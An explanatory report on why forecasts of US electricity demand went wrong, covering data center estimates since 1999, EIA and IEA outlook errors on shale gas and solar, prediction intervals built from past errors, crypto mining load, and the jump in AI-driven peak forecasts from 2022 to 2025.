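Based on Koomey's figures, roughly 19 TWh of the 41 TWh difference between 108 and 67 arose because companies ran fewer servers than IDC had forecast. In 2007 IDC expected 15.4 million ordinary servers in the United States by 2010, but there were about 11.5 million. Roughly another 16 TWh comes from assuming that electricity use per server stayed level, and about 6 TWh from more efficient cooling and power supply.

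The 2008 financial crisis explains part of the shortfall in servers, and nobody could fairly have expected the 2007 study to include it. But growth in the number of servers had begun to slow by early 2007 because companies had started using virtualization, software that lets one physical server do the work of several.

The projection was conditional, and the same report contained a scenario with better operating practices that roughly matched the outcome. Still, the researchers who had shown that Mills's starting point was eight times too high also overestimated growth when they extended a recent trend. Their good measurements of current use gave them little information about how long the doubling would last.

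### Why use stayed nearly flat

US data centers' electricity use grew by nearly 90% between 2000 and 2005, but by only 24% over the next five years and 4% from 2010 to 2014. The Berkeley Lab report projected another 4% increase by 2020, to 73 TWh. Growth was also slow worldwide. Eric Masanet and others, writing in Science in 2020, found that the electricity use of the world's data centers rose only 6% between 2010 and 2018, while the computing they did grew by about 550%.

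Virtualization saved power by reducing the number of machines, since a server that is switched on but idle still uses a lot of power. Two servers that are each busy half the time can do the work of ten that are each busy 10% of the time, so a company can switch off the other eight. Some companies had even more to gain. Koomey cites anecdotal evidence that 10% to 30% of the servers in many data centers were running without doing anything useful.

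Data centers also used less electricity for cooling and power supply. Engineers measure this with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity used by the whole building divided by the electricity used by its computing equipment. Two surveys around 2010 found average PUEs of 1.83 and 1.92, so cooling and other overheads used almost as much electricity as the computers. Some buildings run by large cloud companies had a PUE below 1.1. These companies could also keep their servers busier than a company with a server room in its own office, so customers who moved their work from such rooms to the cloud benefited from both improvements.

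Much of this saving could happen only once. Moving a given computing load from a building with a PUE of 1.9 to one with a PUE of 1.1 cuts its electricity use by 42%. After that, removing all the remaining overhead would save only another 9%, because PUE cannot fall below 1. Two servers that are each busy half the time can at best be replaced by one that is always busy, and customers can leave their old server rooms only once. Chip manufacturers, however, kept reducing the energy needed for each calculation. Once the other gains ran out, electricity use would stay flat only if chip efficiency improved as fast as computing grew.

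### Right about the direction, wrong about the date

Mills and Huber expected growth in computing to exceed improvements in efficiency. As a forecast of electricity demand, this was wrong for twenty years and then came true, as data centers account for most of the load that PJM expects to add in the decade to 2036. Mills and Huber also predicted in Forbes that the digital economy would bring new high-voltage lines as well as fiber-optic cables. Computers still use far less than half of the country's electricity, so they were wrong about the size of the demand as well as the date. But they were right that nothing in physics or economics guarantees that efficient machines will use less electricity in total.

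Building early would have been expensive. A utility that believed the predictions might have spent $1 billion in 2000 on a plant for computers that arrived in 2020. If its investors required 8% a year, the plant would have had to be worth $4.7 billion by 2020 for them to break even, with half of its 40-year life already over. A planner who knew the demand would come in 2020 should still have waited, since even a large power plant takes only about a decade to build. That planner needed a warning around 2010, when data center electricity use had almost stopped growing.

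The Berkeley measurements could disprove a claim about present electricity use, but they could only make a claim about the distant future more or less plausible. Koomey's team said in its first memo that it was not assessing Mills's claims about future growth, and in 2002 Koomey and his co-authors called the 50% forecast speculative at best.

By the late 2010s, forecasters had good reasons to distrust predictions of a surge. The 1999 forecast had failed, the 2007 projection had been far too high, and efficiency gains had offset an enormous increase in computing. The 1999 forecast became a standard warning. NASEO (2026), the association of state energy officials, still used it in a slide presentation as an example of poor forecasting, comparing it with the 2% of electricity that data centers used in 2010. The comparison is partly unfair to Mills and Huber, because their figure also covered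 PCs, telephone networks and factories.

Craig, Gadgil and Koomey wrote, in a passage that Berkeley Lab quoted in 2002, that planners should "adopt strategies that are less dependent on forecasts" when the key variables are impossible to foresee. For a utility in 2018, that could have meant preparing sites and permits for plants it might never build. But utilities had little reason to pay for such preparations, because the trend of the 2010s pointed to almost no growth. That trend included savings from virtualization and better cooling that data centers could not repeat when demand from AI arrived.

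## Energy agency outlooks that missed shale gas and solar power, 2000–2025

The EIA and the IEA, like the researchers who overestimated data center growth in 2007, build no power plants. They earn no return on capital and the public doesn't blame them for blackouts, so their record shows how forecasting methods perform without the two motives that make utilities' errors hard to interpret.

### EIA's errors in both directions

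EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) compares two decades of outlooks with what happened. The outlooks repeatedly overestimated how much energy Americans would use. Energy use stayed roughly flat from the mid-2000s even as the population grew, and electricity sales also fell short of the projections. Coal use declined faster than EIA had expected.

The same outlooks underestimated the country's production of gas, oil, wind power and solar power. The unexpected gas came from shale, a dense rock that drillers crack by drilling sideways and pumping in fluid at high pressure. From about 2008, longer wells and better cracking techniques raised output beyond what EIA had assumed in its model.

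EIA also publishes side cases, which change a few assumptions at a time. Its High Oil and Gas Supply case assumes larger resources and faster progress in drilling, but actual gas output exceeded even that case in some years. One reason is that EIA builds such cases by adjusting the baseline, so they cover only errors about as large as the modelers imagined when they chose it. In the 2026 outlook, the high case makes drilling technology improve 50% faster than in the baseline. If the baseline rate were 2% a year, the high case would use 3%, and after ten years the two would differ by only about 10%. If the true rate were 8%, productivity would more than double in that time, far above both cases.

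Turner (2022), an environmental studies professor at Wellesley College, compared EIA's 2001 outlook with the outcome in 2020.

| | EIA's 2001 projection for 2020 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in electricity demand | 34% | 14% |
| Growth in coal-fired generation | 27% | −60% |
| Wind and solar, share of electricity demand | 0.5% | 12% |
| Carbon dioxide from electricity (billion metric tons) | 2.73 | 1.55 |

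EIA correctly projected that gas-fired generation would nearly triple, but it expected the main reason to be more efficient gas plants, not cheap shale gas. Its errors partly offset one another, because total demand grew less than it expected while gas replaced coal-fired generation that it had expected to keep growing. Its electricity price projections were also close, since cheap gas and renewables made up for higher capital costs. Someone who checked only gas-fired generation and electricity prices would have concluded that EIA's model represented the power industry well.

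No single motive explains this record. An agency that wanted more plants would have reason to overestimate demand, but EIA greatly underestimated electricity sales in the 1990s, according to *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017). The Energy Watch Group, a German-led nonprofit, has accused the IEA of publishing misleading projections of wind and solar power, according to pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. A preference for fossil fuels would not explain EIA's errors, though, because EIA also underestimated American oil and gas production. EIA's mistaken outlooks all kept the energy system close to its recent past, with steady growth in demand, plenty of coal and only a small role for new technologies.

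### The IEA's flat line for solar power

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted the IEA's successive projections of annual solar installations against the actual figures. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth?* (2017) describes an early version covering 13 outlooks. The actual line curves steeply upward, and a nearly level line branches off it for each outlook. Every year the IEA raised the starting point to match the latest installations, then projected little or no further growth.

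| Year of outlook | Additions the IEA projected (GW a year) | Actual additions (GW a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 33 in 2017 | about 100 by 2018 |
| 2016 | about 50, then levelling off and declining | about 100 by 2018 |
| 2018 | a decline to 90 by 2035 | almost 135 in 2020 |
| 2022 (most ambitious scenario) | a peak of 657 in 2040 | about 600 in 2024 |
| 2025 | an average of 540 to 650 until 2035 | not yet known |

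The 2012 figure comes from a five-year market forecast, reported year by year in pv magazine's *Global installed PV capacity to hit 230 GW; consolidation will continue* (2012). Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* (2024) gives the 2016 projection, and pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) gives the 2018 projection. Even when the IEA expected growth, it expected growth to slow immediately. Additions rose 23% in 2020, to almost 135 GW, and the IEA then forecast that they would pass 160 GW by 2022, according to PV Tech's *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records*. That is a rise of about 19% over two years.

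The errors in total capacity were even larger. The IEA's 2010 outlook projected that the world would have 180 GW of solar panels in 2024. The world reached that total in January 2015, according to pv magazine's *IEA talks Energy Transition, but still low-balls future growth*. De l'Epine (2025), of the IEA's own solar research program, reported 2,250 GW for 2024, more than twelve times the projection.

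The agency forecast total energy demand more accurately than solar power. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer of LUT University in Finland studied every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022 and reported in pv magazine that the projections of total demand were largely accurate. Total demand is the sum of many uses that change slowly and in different directions. Solar was a tiny part of that total but doubled every few years, so an error in its forecast growth rate compounded for years before it could affect the total.

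The projection of level annual solar additions may yet turn out to be right. In October 2025 the IEA cut its forecast of renewable energy growth to 2030 by 5%, mainly because of solar, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). De l'Epine's slides anticipated about 700 GW of additions in 2025, but he asked what would come after that, since overcapacity was endangering manufacturers and policy was beginning to hold the market back. Touriño Jacobo's *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (2026) reports that the IEA's latest forecast is for 3,600 GW between 2026 and 2031. If that includes both end years, it is 600 GW a year, about the same as in 2024. A forecaster who repeats a level projection every year will be right when growth stops, but planners can't use the projection to tell when that will happen.

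### Why the projections stayed low

EIA attributes some of its forecast errors to its assumption that current law will not change. New efficiency standards have usually reduced energy use, so projections that leave them out overestimate demand. EIA's model also let tax credits for wind and solar expire on schedule, but Congress extended them several times, so its projections of renewable energy were too low. The assumption doesn't explain why EIA missed the shale boom, which came from better drilling.

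The IEA's central scenario in the late 2010s, called New Policies, already allowed for some policy change by assuming that governments would renew policies when they expired. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* compared it with a scenario in which they lapsed. In the 2017 outlook, renewal almost doubled annual solar installations by 2040. Koomey concluded that the IEA treated policy as the main, perhaps only, driver of solar power, but pointed out that this did not justify projecting flat annual installations. If policy had caused ten years of rapid growth, the same policies should have kept causing it.

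Limits built into the models are another possible cause. Modelers often cap the share of power that solar and wind can supply, because their variable output makes the grid harder to balance. Once a model reaches its cap, cheaper panels don't change the result. Koomey only suspected that the IEA's model had such a cap, but recalled finding three layers of them for wind in EIA's model around 1999. Those caps held wind back even when the researchers added a high carbon tax. Lopez and colleagues found that the IEA's model seemed to include only large batteries owned by power companies. Household batteries and parked electric cars could also store midday solar power, so leaving them out would make the model understate how useful solar is.

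The model's cost assumptions were also out of date. The Energy Watch Group found that the solar industry had already achieved in 2015 the investment costs that the IEA assumed for 2025 to 2040, according to pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO* (2015).

Updating the costs every year would not have fixed this, because the cost of solar panels depends on how many the world has made. Wright's law, named after an engineer who described the pattern in aircraft manufacturing in 1936, holds that the unit cost of a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. For solar panels Koomey puts the fall at 20% to 25%. If r is that percentage, then:

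new cost = old cost × (1 − r)ⁿ, where n is the number of doublings

The world had about 305 GW of solar panels at the end of 2016, according to Business Insider. If it had added a constant 100 GW a year for the next 20 years, the total would have reached 2,305 GW, which is 2.9 doublings. If r, the cost reduction per doubling, is 20%, the cost would have fallen to 0.8^2.9 = 52% of its starting level. With r at 25%, it would have fallen to 43%. A forecast of level additions therefore implies that annual purchases stay the same even as panels become about half as expensive. In fact, buyers bought more as costs fell, and the world reached almost the same total in eight years instead of 20.

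Lower costs attract more buyers, production rises, and costs fall again. A model that takes costs as a fixed input, even an accurate one, leaves out this feedback loop, so its projections will be too low for as long as the loop operates.

A forecaster cannot use Wright's law alone to predict when solar power will grow, because the cost of panels depends on how many have been sold, and sales depend on the cost. The forecaster also needs to estimate how strongly buyers respond to lower costs, and that response can weaken. In its 2026 outlook, EIA notes that solar plants tend to push down the price of electricity at midday, when they sell most of their power. Each doubling of total panel sales also requires twice as many panels as the one before.

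### Whether a projection can be wrong

EIA tells its critics that its projections are conditional and "not statements of what will happen". On this view, critics who compare the projections with outcomes are wrongly treating them as predictions.

To estimate what a proposed law would do, an analyst runs the model with and without the law and compares the results, so EIA calls its baseline an "experimental control". If the baseline included EIA's guesses about future laws, the comparison would no longer isolate the proposal's effect. Forecasting what Congress will do would also require a government statistical agency to make political judgments. EIA publishes its assumptions, has made its model open source, runs ten other cases, and reports its past misses. It now calls the Reference case the "Counterfactual Baseline", which makes the baseline's role as a point of comparison more explicit.

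EIA's 2026 outlook shows how much a forecast can depend on one legal assumption. The baseline keeps the 2024 federal emission standards for cars, and electric vehicles make up more than 40% of the cars on the road in 2050. Without the standards, the share is about 18%, and electricity sales are 9% lower than in the baseline. A later government's repeal of the standards would not be a fair reason to call the baseline a bad forecast.

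But the defense covers only errors caused by a broken assumption about law or some other stated condition. EIA's low estimates of drilling productivity were its best technical judgment rather than a hypothetical, and they were wrong. The IEA's 2012 market outlook is an even clearer case, because it was a forecast, not a scenario. It put total solar capacity at 140 GW at the end of 2014, and the world passed 180 GW a month later.

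Researchers could measure how much of an outlook's error came from its assumptions by rerunning an old edition of the model with the laws, economic growth and fuel prices that actually occurred. Any remaining error would come from the model itself. Sanstad and colleagues ran a version of this test on energy models from 1980, but corrected only prices. EIA's model is now open to anyone, so outsiders could run the full test on its recent editions.

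The defense also depends on readers treating the projections as conditional, but Kaack and colleagues found that decision makers often use such projections as forecasts, with little or no discussion of uncertainty. The condition can also be lost when one organization reuses another's numbers. PJM's equipment data derive from EIA's outlook, so a calculation that assumes unchanged law becomes part of PJM's "50/50" forecast.

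The IEA has done more than EIA to encourage readers to treat its outlooks as predictions. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) quotes the IEA describing its outlook as the world's "most authoritative source of energy-market analysis and projections". IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2024* (2024) presents the central scenario as giving a sense of the energy sector's "direction of travel", which is close to a prediction. When the 2025 edition appeared, many readers asked which scenario was the most likely, according to RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis*. The question was reasonable, because a utility can't split a plant between scenarios and so needs to know how likely each one is.

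### Attaching past errors to new projections

In 2017, Kaack, Apt, Morgan and McSharry proposed a way to supply those probabilities without changing EIA's model. Their method, the empirical prediction interval, puts a range around a new projection and bases its width on the forecaster's past errors. Weather services use the same idea to draw the cone around a hurricane's expected track.

"Empirical Prediction Intervals Improve Energy Forecasting" (2017) compares projections of 18 quantities in the US Energy Information Administration's outlooks from 1982 to 2016 with the outcomes. The error is the projection divided by the actual figure, minus 1, so a projection of 110 for an outcome of 100 has an error of +10%. The paper groups the errors by how many years ahead each projection was made, because errors grow the further ahead a projection looks. For prices it uses logarithms, since a price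 can triple but can't fall by more than 100%.

They then calculated the standard deviation of the errors for each number of years ahead.

| Years ahead | Electricity sales | Natural gas production | Natural gas price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 4.0% | a factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | 4.4% | 10.4% | a factor of 1.8 |
| 10 | 8.0% | 12.9% | a factor of 2.2 |

A planner can apply the table's spread to the newest projection. If EIA projects electricity sales of 4,000 TWh in ten years, the one-standard-deviation range is 4,000/1.08 = 3,704 TWh to 4,000/0.92 = 4,348 TWh. If errors follow a bell curve, the outcome should fall inside that range about 68% of the time. A gas price projection of $4 would have a range of $1.81 to $8.85, too wide for a planner to rely on the projection heavily.

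The last step is to check coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the range. The researchers set the widths from the record up to 2002 and tested them on the outlooks from 2003 to 2014, leaving out 2009, so that the widths were not tested on the same errors used to set them. They scored each method on whether it gave high probability to what happened without making the range needlessly wide. Bell curves based on past errors scored better than the range of EIA's own scenarios for all 18 quantities. The scenarios covered only 14% of outcomes, so a planner who treated the highest and lowest cases as limits would have been wrong about six times out of seven. However, EIA does not intend the scenarios to cover any particular share of outcomes, and each changes only one or a few assumptions.

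Kaack and colleagues found that correcting projections for past bias, for example by lowering them 5% if earlier ones had been 5% too high, made them worse for all but two quantities, coal production and household energy use. Outlooks for electricity sales were too low at first and too high later, so a correction based on the earlier errors would have raised forecasts that were already too high. The IEA's solar projections were too low every time, so a correction would have helped. A planner who sees several errors in the same direction can't tell from those errors alone whether the next one will be in that direction too.

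The method assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, and a trend break violates that assumption. If electricity sales are projected to grow 1% a year for ten years, the 8% spread gives a range of two standard deviations that should cover 95% of outcomes and includes growth of up to 2.8% a year. That range would contain a moderate surprise, such as the 2.1% a year that EIA reports for the five years to 2025, after 15 nearly flat years. Ten years of 4% growth would fall far outside it. A bell curve fitted to calm decades would treat such growth as almost impossible, perhaps only because nothing like it happened in those decades.

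The record of past errors also provides less evidence than it seems to. Kaack and colleagues had only 23 measured errors for projections ten years ahead, and because successive editions overlap, these amount to far fewer separate tests. Errors from a sudden change enter the record and widen the error range based on it only after the change has happened, too late for anyone who had to decide before then.

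Over the test period, a forecast of no change beat EIA's projections for ten of the 18 quantities, including electricity sales. A planner who assumed no change from 2020 would have underestimated 2025 electricity sales by about 10%, although the pandemic had depressed demand in 2020. Calculating a range from past errors is even less useful for data center servers, because EIA has almost no past errors for them. It only recently modified its model to report them separately from other office computing, for a side case in its 2026 outlook.

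## Forecasting electricity demand from crypto mining, 2017–2024

EIA had no past errors in forecasting cryptocurrency mining to learn from, and it did not know how much electricity miners were already using. Miners run specialized computers around the clock to earn digital coins, mostly Bitcoin. EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) put their share of US electricity consumption at between 0.6% and 2.3%, a nearly fourfold range.

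### When it pays to mine

Miners, rather than a bank, keep Bitcoin's accounts. Their computers compete to guess the answer to a puzzle, and the winner adds the latest batch of transactions, called a block, to a shared record and receives new bitcoins and fees. According to the IEA's *Bitcoin energy use*, the puzzle gets harder as computing power joins the network, so that someone wins about every ten minutes. Extra machines therefore divide the same reward among more competitors instead of producing more coins.

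Electricity accounts for more than 80% of miners' cash operating costs, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). An owner who already has a machine mainly needs to compare what it earns with what its power costs. Suppose a machine draws 1 kW and earns $2 a day. It uses 24 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day, so:

break-even price of electricity = $2 / 24 kWh = 8.3 cents per kWh

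If the owner pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the machine costs $1.20 a day to run and earns 80 cents more than that. If the price of Bitcoin halves, the break-even electricity price falls to 4.2 cents and the owner should switch the machine off. A newer machine that makes twice as many guesses with the same power earns twice as much, so its owner can keep running it. Once enough old machines stop, the puzzle gets easier and the remaining ones earn more.

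Utilities usually forecast demand from population, income and weather, which are of little use for predicting demand from crypto mining. Miners can also move to wherever power is cheaper, because they often keep their machines in shipping containers.

The same calculation gives an upper limit on the whole network's electricity use. Miners earned about $3.4 billion in 2017, according to Houy (2019). At 5 cents per kWh, that would have bought 68 TWh. Miners paying that price could not have used more for long without losing money, even if they had spent nothing on machines.

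### The extrapolations of 2017 and 2018

In December 2017, when Bitcoin's price was at a record high, Jezard reported for the World Economic Forum that mining's energy use was growing 25% a month (*In 2020 Bitcoin will consume more power than the world does today*, 2017). At that rate, Jezard wrote, mining would use as much electricity as the United States in 2019 and as much as the whole world by 2020.

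Growth of 25% a month is more than 14-fold in a year, slightly faster than the growth falsely claimed for internet traffic, and readers could have tested it just as easily. At 5 cents per kWh, using as much electricity as the United States, about 3,900 TWh a year, would cost miners $195 billion, or 57 times what they earned in 2017. Using as much as the whole world, 27,400 TWh, would cost about $1.4 trillion, or 400 times what they earned. Because the network issues new bitcoins on a fixed schedule that halves the number about every four years, covering the larger bill would have required the price of a bitcoin to rise at least 400-fold, unless users paid enormous fees. The price instead fell by 80% between December 2017 and December 2018. In *Talking Sense About Bitcoin Electricity Use*, Koomey called Newsweek's version of the forecast "an invalid extrapolation of oversimplified calculations"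 that could mislead investors.

In October 2018, a team led by Camilo Mora projected in Nature Climate Change that Bitcoin's emissions alone could warm the planet by 2°C as soon as 2033 if people adopted it as quickly as they had adopted other technologies, according to the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *Bitcoin can push global warming above 2°C in a couple decades* (2018). The team multiplied its estimate of emissions per transaction in 2017 by a projected number of transactions, which it based on the spread of 40 technologies.

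Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2019), in *Implausible projections overestimate near-term Bitcoin CO2 emissions*, rebuilt the model and examined its assumptions. Koomey was one of them. Bitcoin users made 104 million transactions in 2017, and the number had grown between 1.3-fold and 2.3-fold a year over the previous five years. Mora's scenarios required the following:

| Scenario | Transactions | Year reached | Implied growth per year from 2017 |
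|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 78 billion | 2019 | 27-fold |
| Median | 11 billion | 2020 | 4.8-fold |
| Slow | 8 billion | 2023 | 2.1-fold |

Masanet and colleagues called all three scenarios highly improbable. Their criticism is weaker for the slow scenario, which required growth within the past range, though near the top of it for six years in a row.

Their objection to using transactions at all applies to every scenario. Adding a block takes a miner the same amount of computing however many transactions it contains, so more transactions do not require more electricity. Eight billion transactions a year would mean about 150,000 in each block. EPRI puts the size of a block at 1 megabyte or less, which would leave under 7 bytes for each transaction, enough for about six letters. To fit that many transactions, users would have had to agree on much larger blocks, which would have spread the network's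 electricity use over more transactions.

Mora's team also made the adoption curves too steep by leaving out each technology's slow early years. For example, it dated the start of household electricity to 1908, when 10% of American homes already had it, but Thomas Edison had begun selling power in Manhattan in 1882. The team then assumed that the efficiency of mining machines would stay the same for 100 years.

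The forecast's starting point was also too high. Mora's model implied that miners used 114 TWh in 2017, but at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour their revenue could have paid for only 68 TWh. The team matched each block with a machine chosen at random from a list of 62, many of them too inefficient to be worth running. Houy found that only 12 of the 62 were profitable all year, and that with the full list, miners would have spent $6.4 billion on electricity to earn $3.4 billion. When Masanet and colleagues removed the unprofitable machines, the model's 2017 estimate fell to 28 TWh.

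The two rebuttals estimated 2017 emissions at 15.5 and 15.7 million tonnes, compared with Mora's 69 million. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both reran Mora's model with nearly the same correction. Houy's estimates ranged from 2.9 to 35.1 million tonnes, depending on which profitable machines miners used. The rebuttals therefore show convincingly that 69 million was too high but do not establish the true figure.

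### Estimating what miners used

The IEA estimated that Bitcoin mining used about 45 TWh in 2018. The best-known running estimate, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, was 89 TWh for 2021 and 120 TWh for 2023. By these estimates, mining's electricity use grew about 22% a year from 2018 to 2023, whereas forecasters in 2017 had expected 25% a month. Mining did not use as much as 114 TWh, the figure Mora's model gave for 2017, until about 2023.

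No one can meter the whole network, so the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates its electricity use. The Centre knows how many guesses the network makes each second and what miners earn, but not which machines they own. Its *Methodology* assumes that electricity costs 5 cents per kWh, rules out machines that would lose money at that price, and calculates three cases.

| Case | Machines in use | Power usage effectiveness (PUE) | Estimated load, end of January 2024 |
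|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | The most efficient available | 1.01 | 9.1 GW |
| Best guess | A mix of profitable models, weighted toward newer ones | 1.10 | 19.0 GW |
| Upper bound | The least efficient that still pay | 1.20 | 44.0 GW |

The price assumption has proved fairly accurate. In a later Cambridge survey, miners reported a median cost of 4.5 cents per kWh, or 5.55 cents with other charges. The mix of machines is harder to estimate. Until 2023, the researchers gave every profitable machine type less than five years old an equal share of the network's computing power. When Bitcoin's price jumped, old machines became profitable again and the model added them back, whether or not miners still had them.

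Cambridge corrected its estimates of Bitcoin's electricity use by giving newer machines more weight (Neumueller, 2023, *Bitcoin electricity consumption*). This cut the estimate for 2021 from 104 to 89 TWh and the estimate for 2022 from 105.3 to 95.5 TWh. The new figures may still be too high, because the revised model could be giving new machines too little weight. It assigned 20.9% of computing power at the end of 2021 to machines less than a year old. At Canaan, a large manufacturer, that year's machine model accounted for 44.8% of all the computing power sold since 2017. However, Canaan has less than a fifth of the market, and some of the machines it sold may not have been running yet.

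### Requests in central Washington

Miners looking for cheap power concentrated in a few places, so a load that was small nationally could overwhelm a local utility. Grant PUD, the public utility district for Grant County in central Washington State, had an average load of 590 MW in January 2018. It had more than 80 applications and inquiries for over 800 MW of new service at the time, the Columbia Basin Herald reported. By May it had more than 125 requests for over 2,000 MW, about three quarters of them from crypto companies, according to Grant PUD's *Recap* (2018). The district stopped accepting applications for new industrial connections while it worked out a policy.

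That month Grant PUD's commissioners created a class of customers called "evolving industries". Under the utility's *New connection policy to protect core customers and provide certainty*, these customers would wait behind traditional businesses and pay in advance for the equipment needed to serve them. The proposed rate for larger ones was 7.1 cents per kWh plus $6 for each kW of demand, or about 7.9 cents per kWh for a machine that runs constantly, if the demand charge is monthly. At that rate, the machine in the earlier example, with a break-even price of 8.3 cents, would have earned almost nothing. Neighboring Chelan PUD also raised its rates for miners, but only Grant was sued in federal court, according to Northwest News Network's *Cryptocurrency miners go to federal court to block 'crippling' electric rate hike*.

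Crypto companies in Grant County used an average of 22.5 MW in early 2020, up from 8.7 MW in 2017, the Columbia Basin Herald reported. If miners had asked for three quarters of the 2,000 MW requested, that increase represents a realization rate (the share of requested load that appears on the grid) below 1%. A year later, Schweizer (2021) reported in *Cryptocurrency rates subject of Grant PUD commission discussion* that the industry's demand had fallen so far that it no longer qualified for the special class.

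A planner who treated the requests as a forecast would have prepared for more than four times the existing average load. But the miners may have been serious when they applied. The district froze applications, raised prices and demanded money up front just as the value of Bitcoin collapsed, and any of these could have driven applicants away.

Idaho Power tried to avoid the need to forecast mining demand. The Idaho Public Utilities Commission's *Reconsideration Order No. 35550* (2022) describes the utility's request for a special tariff under which miners would pay the cost of supplying each additional unit of energy and the company could disconnect them whenever it chose. The utility argued that miners could set up anywhere, "from abandoned warehouses to stacked rail cars". If a utility can disconnect a customer when demand peaks, it does not have to build a plant to serve that customer,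 so a mistaken forecast costs other customers much less.

Grant PUD later faced another wave of requests for power. The American Public Power Association reported that 75 applicants wanted 2,897 MW, including 1,568 MW for data centers, when the district's July peak was about 1,050 MW. The district still has the special rate in 2026.

### China's ban and the move to Texas

China cracked down on mining in 2021, and many miners moved to the United States. Cambridge estimated that the US share of Bitcoin mining rose from 3.4% in January 2020 to 37.8% in January 2022. Even if mining worldwide had not grown, this would have raised US mining load about elevenfold in two years. An econometric model fitted to American data could not have predicted a decision by the Chinese government. A shortage of space for mining machines then slowed the growth in load, and Neumueller cites evidence that owners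 had to leave even new machines in warehouses.

Texas attracted the largest requests. NERC reported in 2023 that ERCOT had requests for 41 GW of new mining capacity and had approved planning studies for 9 GW of it. EPRI, citing the Energy Department, put US crypto mining's electricity use at around 50 TWh in 2024, which would take about 7 GW of capacity running 80% of the time. So even if every American miner had been in Texas, less than a fifth of the 41 GW would have been running by 2024. The 9 GW was a much better guide to the scale, although some of the projects may have been due to open after 2024.

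To forecast peak demand, planners also have to judge when miners will switch off. ERCOT calls customers that can do this large flexible loads, and its program for them enlisted up to 1,530 MW that would cut back at peak times. A miner who pays the wholesale price should stop when it rises above the machine's break-even price, which is $83 per megawatt-hour in the earlier example. If Bitcoin's price doubled, the same miner would keep running up to $167. Such a mine can add a lot to annual energy use but almost nothing to the peak. A miner with a fixed-price contract has no such reason to stop unless someone pays them to. Planners therefore need to know the miners' contracts as well as the size of their sites.

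### The survey that EIA withdrew

EIA estimated that crypto mining used 25 to 91 TWh a year, or 0.6% to 2.3% of US electricity use, by multiplying Cambridge's global estimates by a US share of 38%. That share was two years old, and EIA had to assume it had not changed, although miners had just shown how quickly they could move. To check the range, EIA searched company reports, news articles and miners' letters to Congress. It found 137 mining sites and could estimate the maximum power of 101 of them, a total of 10,275 MW. If those sites ran at 80% of capacity, an assumption based on a few sites, they would use about 70 TWh a year, which is within the range.

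EIA then decided to survey the miners directly. On January 26, 2024, the Office of Management and Budget, which approves federal surveys, gave EIA emergency clearance for a mandatory monthly survey from February to July. On February 22 the mining company Riot Platforms and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association that includes Riot, sued, according to Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit, Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024). They objected to what they called "contrived and self-inflicted urgency" and "invasive government data collection". The plaintiffs first won a 14-day delay, and on March 1 the government agreed to withdraw the survey, according to Fortune's *Department of Energy drops emergency survey of Bitcoin miners after legal backlash* (2024).

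The New Civil Liberties Alliance (2024), which represented the plaintiffs, argued that an agency may skip the ordinary approval process only if following it would harm the public, and that EIA had not shown this. The environmental group Sierra Club (2024) answered that mining had already raised prices and the risk of shortages in Texas, and that grid planners needed the data. The plaintiffs' objection to the claim of urgency had some merit, because members of Congress had been asking for such figures for a year before EIA sought emergency clearance, and EIA could have started the ordinary process during that year.

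The survey's six months of readings from each site might have shown how sharply miners cut back when power became expensive, which planners needed to know to forecast the peak, though the survey could not have predicted Bitcoin's price. After the settlement, EIA planned to seek public comment on a new survey, according to Earthjustice's *Cryptocurrency Miners Need to Report their Energy Use*. EPRI still attributed the uncertainty about mining's electricity use in 2024 to the lack of reporting requirements. EIA began pilot surveys of data centers in March 2026, Kearney reported for Reuters.

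### When a mine becomes an AI data center

Some miners have begun using their sites and grid connections for AI computing. In a Cambridge survey covering a little more than half of the network's computing power, about 10% of miners had already moved some power to AI or similar work, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026). More than 40% of the others were definitely exploring it. Neumueller warned that "intent to look into it is not commitment to deploy". AI servers need far more capital than mining machines, as well as better cooling and faster networks, which a site with enough power may lack.

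Converting a crypto mine to an AI data center can raise a peak forecast without a new interconnection request, the application to connect to the grid. Two mining facilities at a former aluminum smelter in Rockdale, Texas, can each require up to 500 MW. A mine of that size that shuts down when power is scarce adds nothing to the peak. If its owner filled it with AI servers that had to keep running, it would add up to 500 MW through the same connection. Annual energy use would change much less, because the mine already ran most of the time. A forecaster who counted the AI data center as entirely new load would count much of that energy twice.

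## The growth in AI demand that forecasts missed, 2020–2025

Utilities' 2022 forecasts included almost none of the AI data centers now planned. Every year, utilities and grid operators send their load forecasts to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) on Form 714. The 2022 filings added up to 24 GW of growth in the national summer peak between 2025 and 2030. The 2025 filings, with one later update, added up to 166 GW. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, between those two sets of forecasts.

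### From 24 GW to 166 GW in three years

The consulting firm Grid Strategies has compiled the filings since 2023. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) compares four forecasts, issued at different times, for the same five years.

| Year of filing | Expected growth in summer peak, 2025–2030 (GW) | Expected peak in 2030 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 | 846 |
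| 2023 | 38 | 867 |
| 2024 | 64 | 893 |
| 2025 | 166 | 995 |

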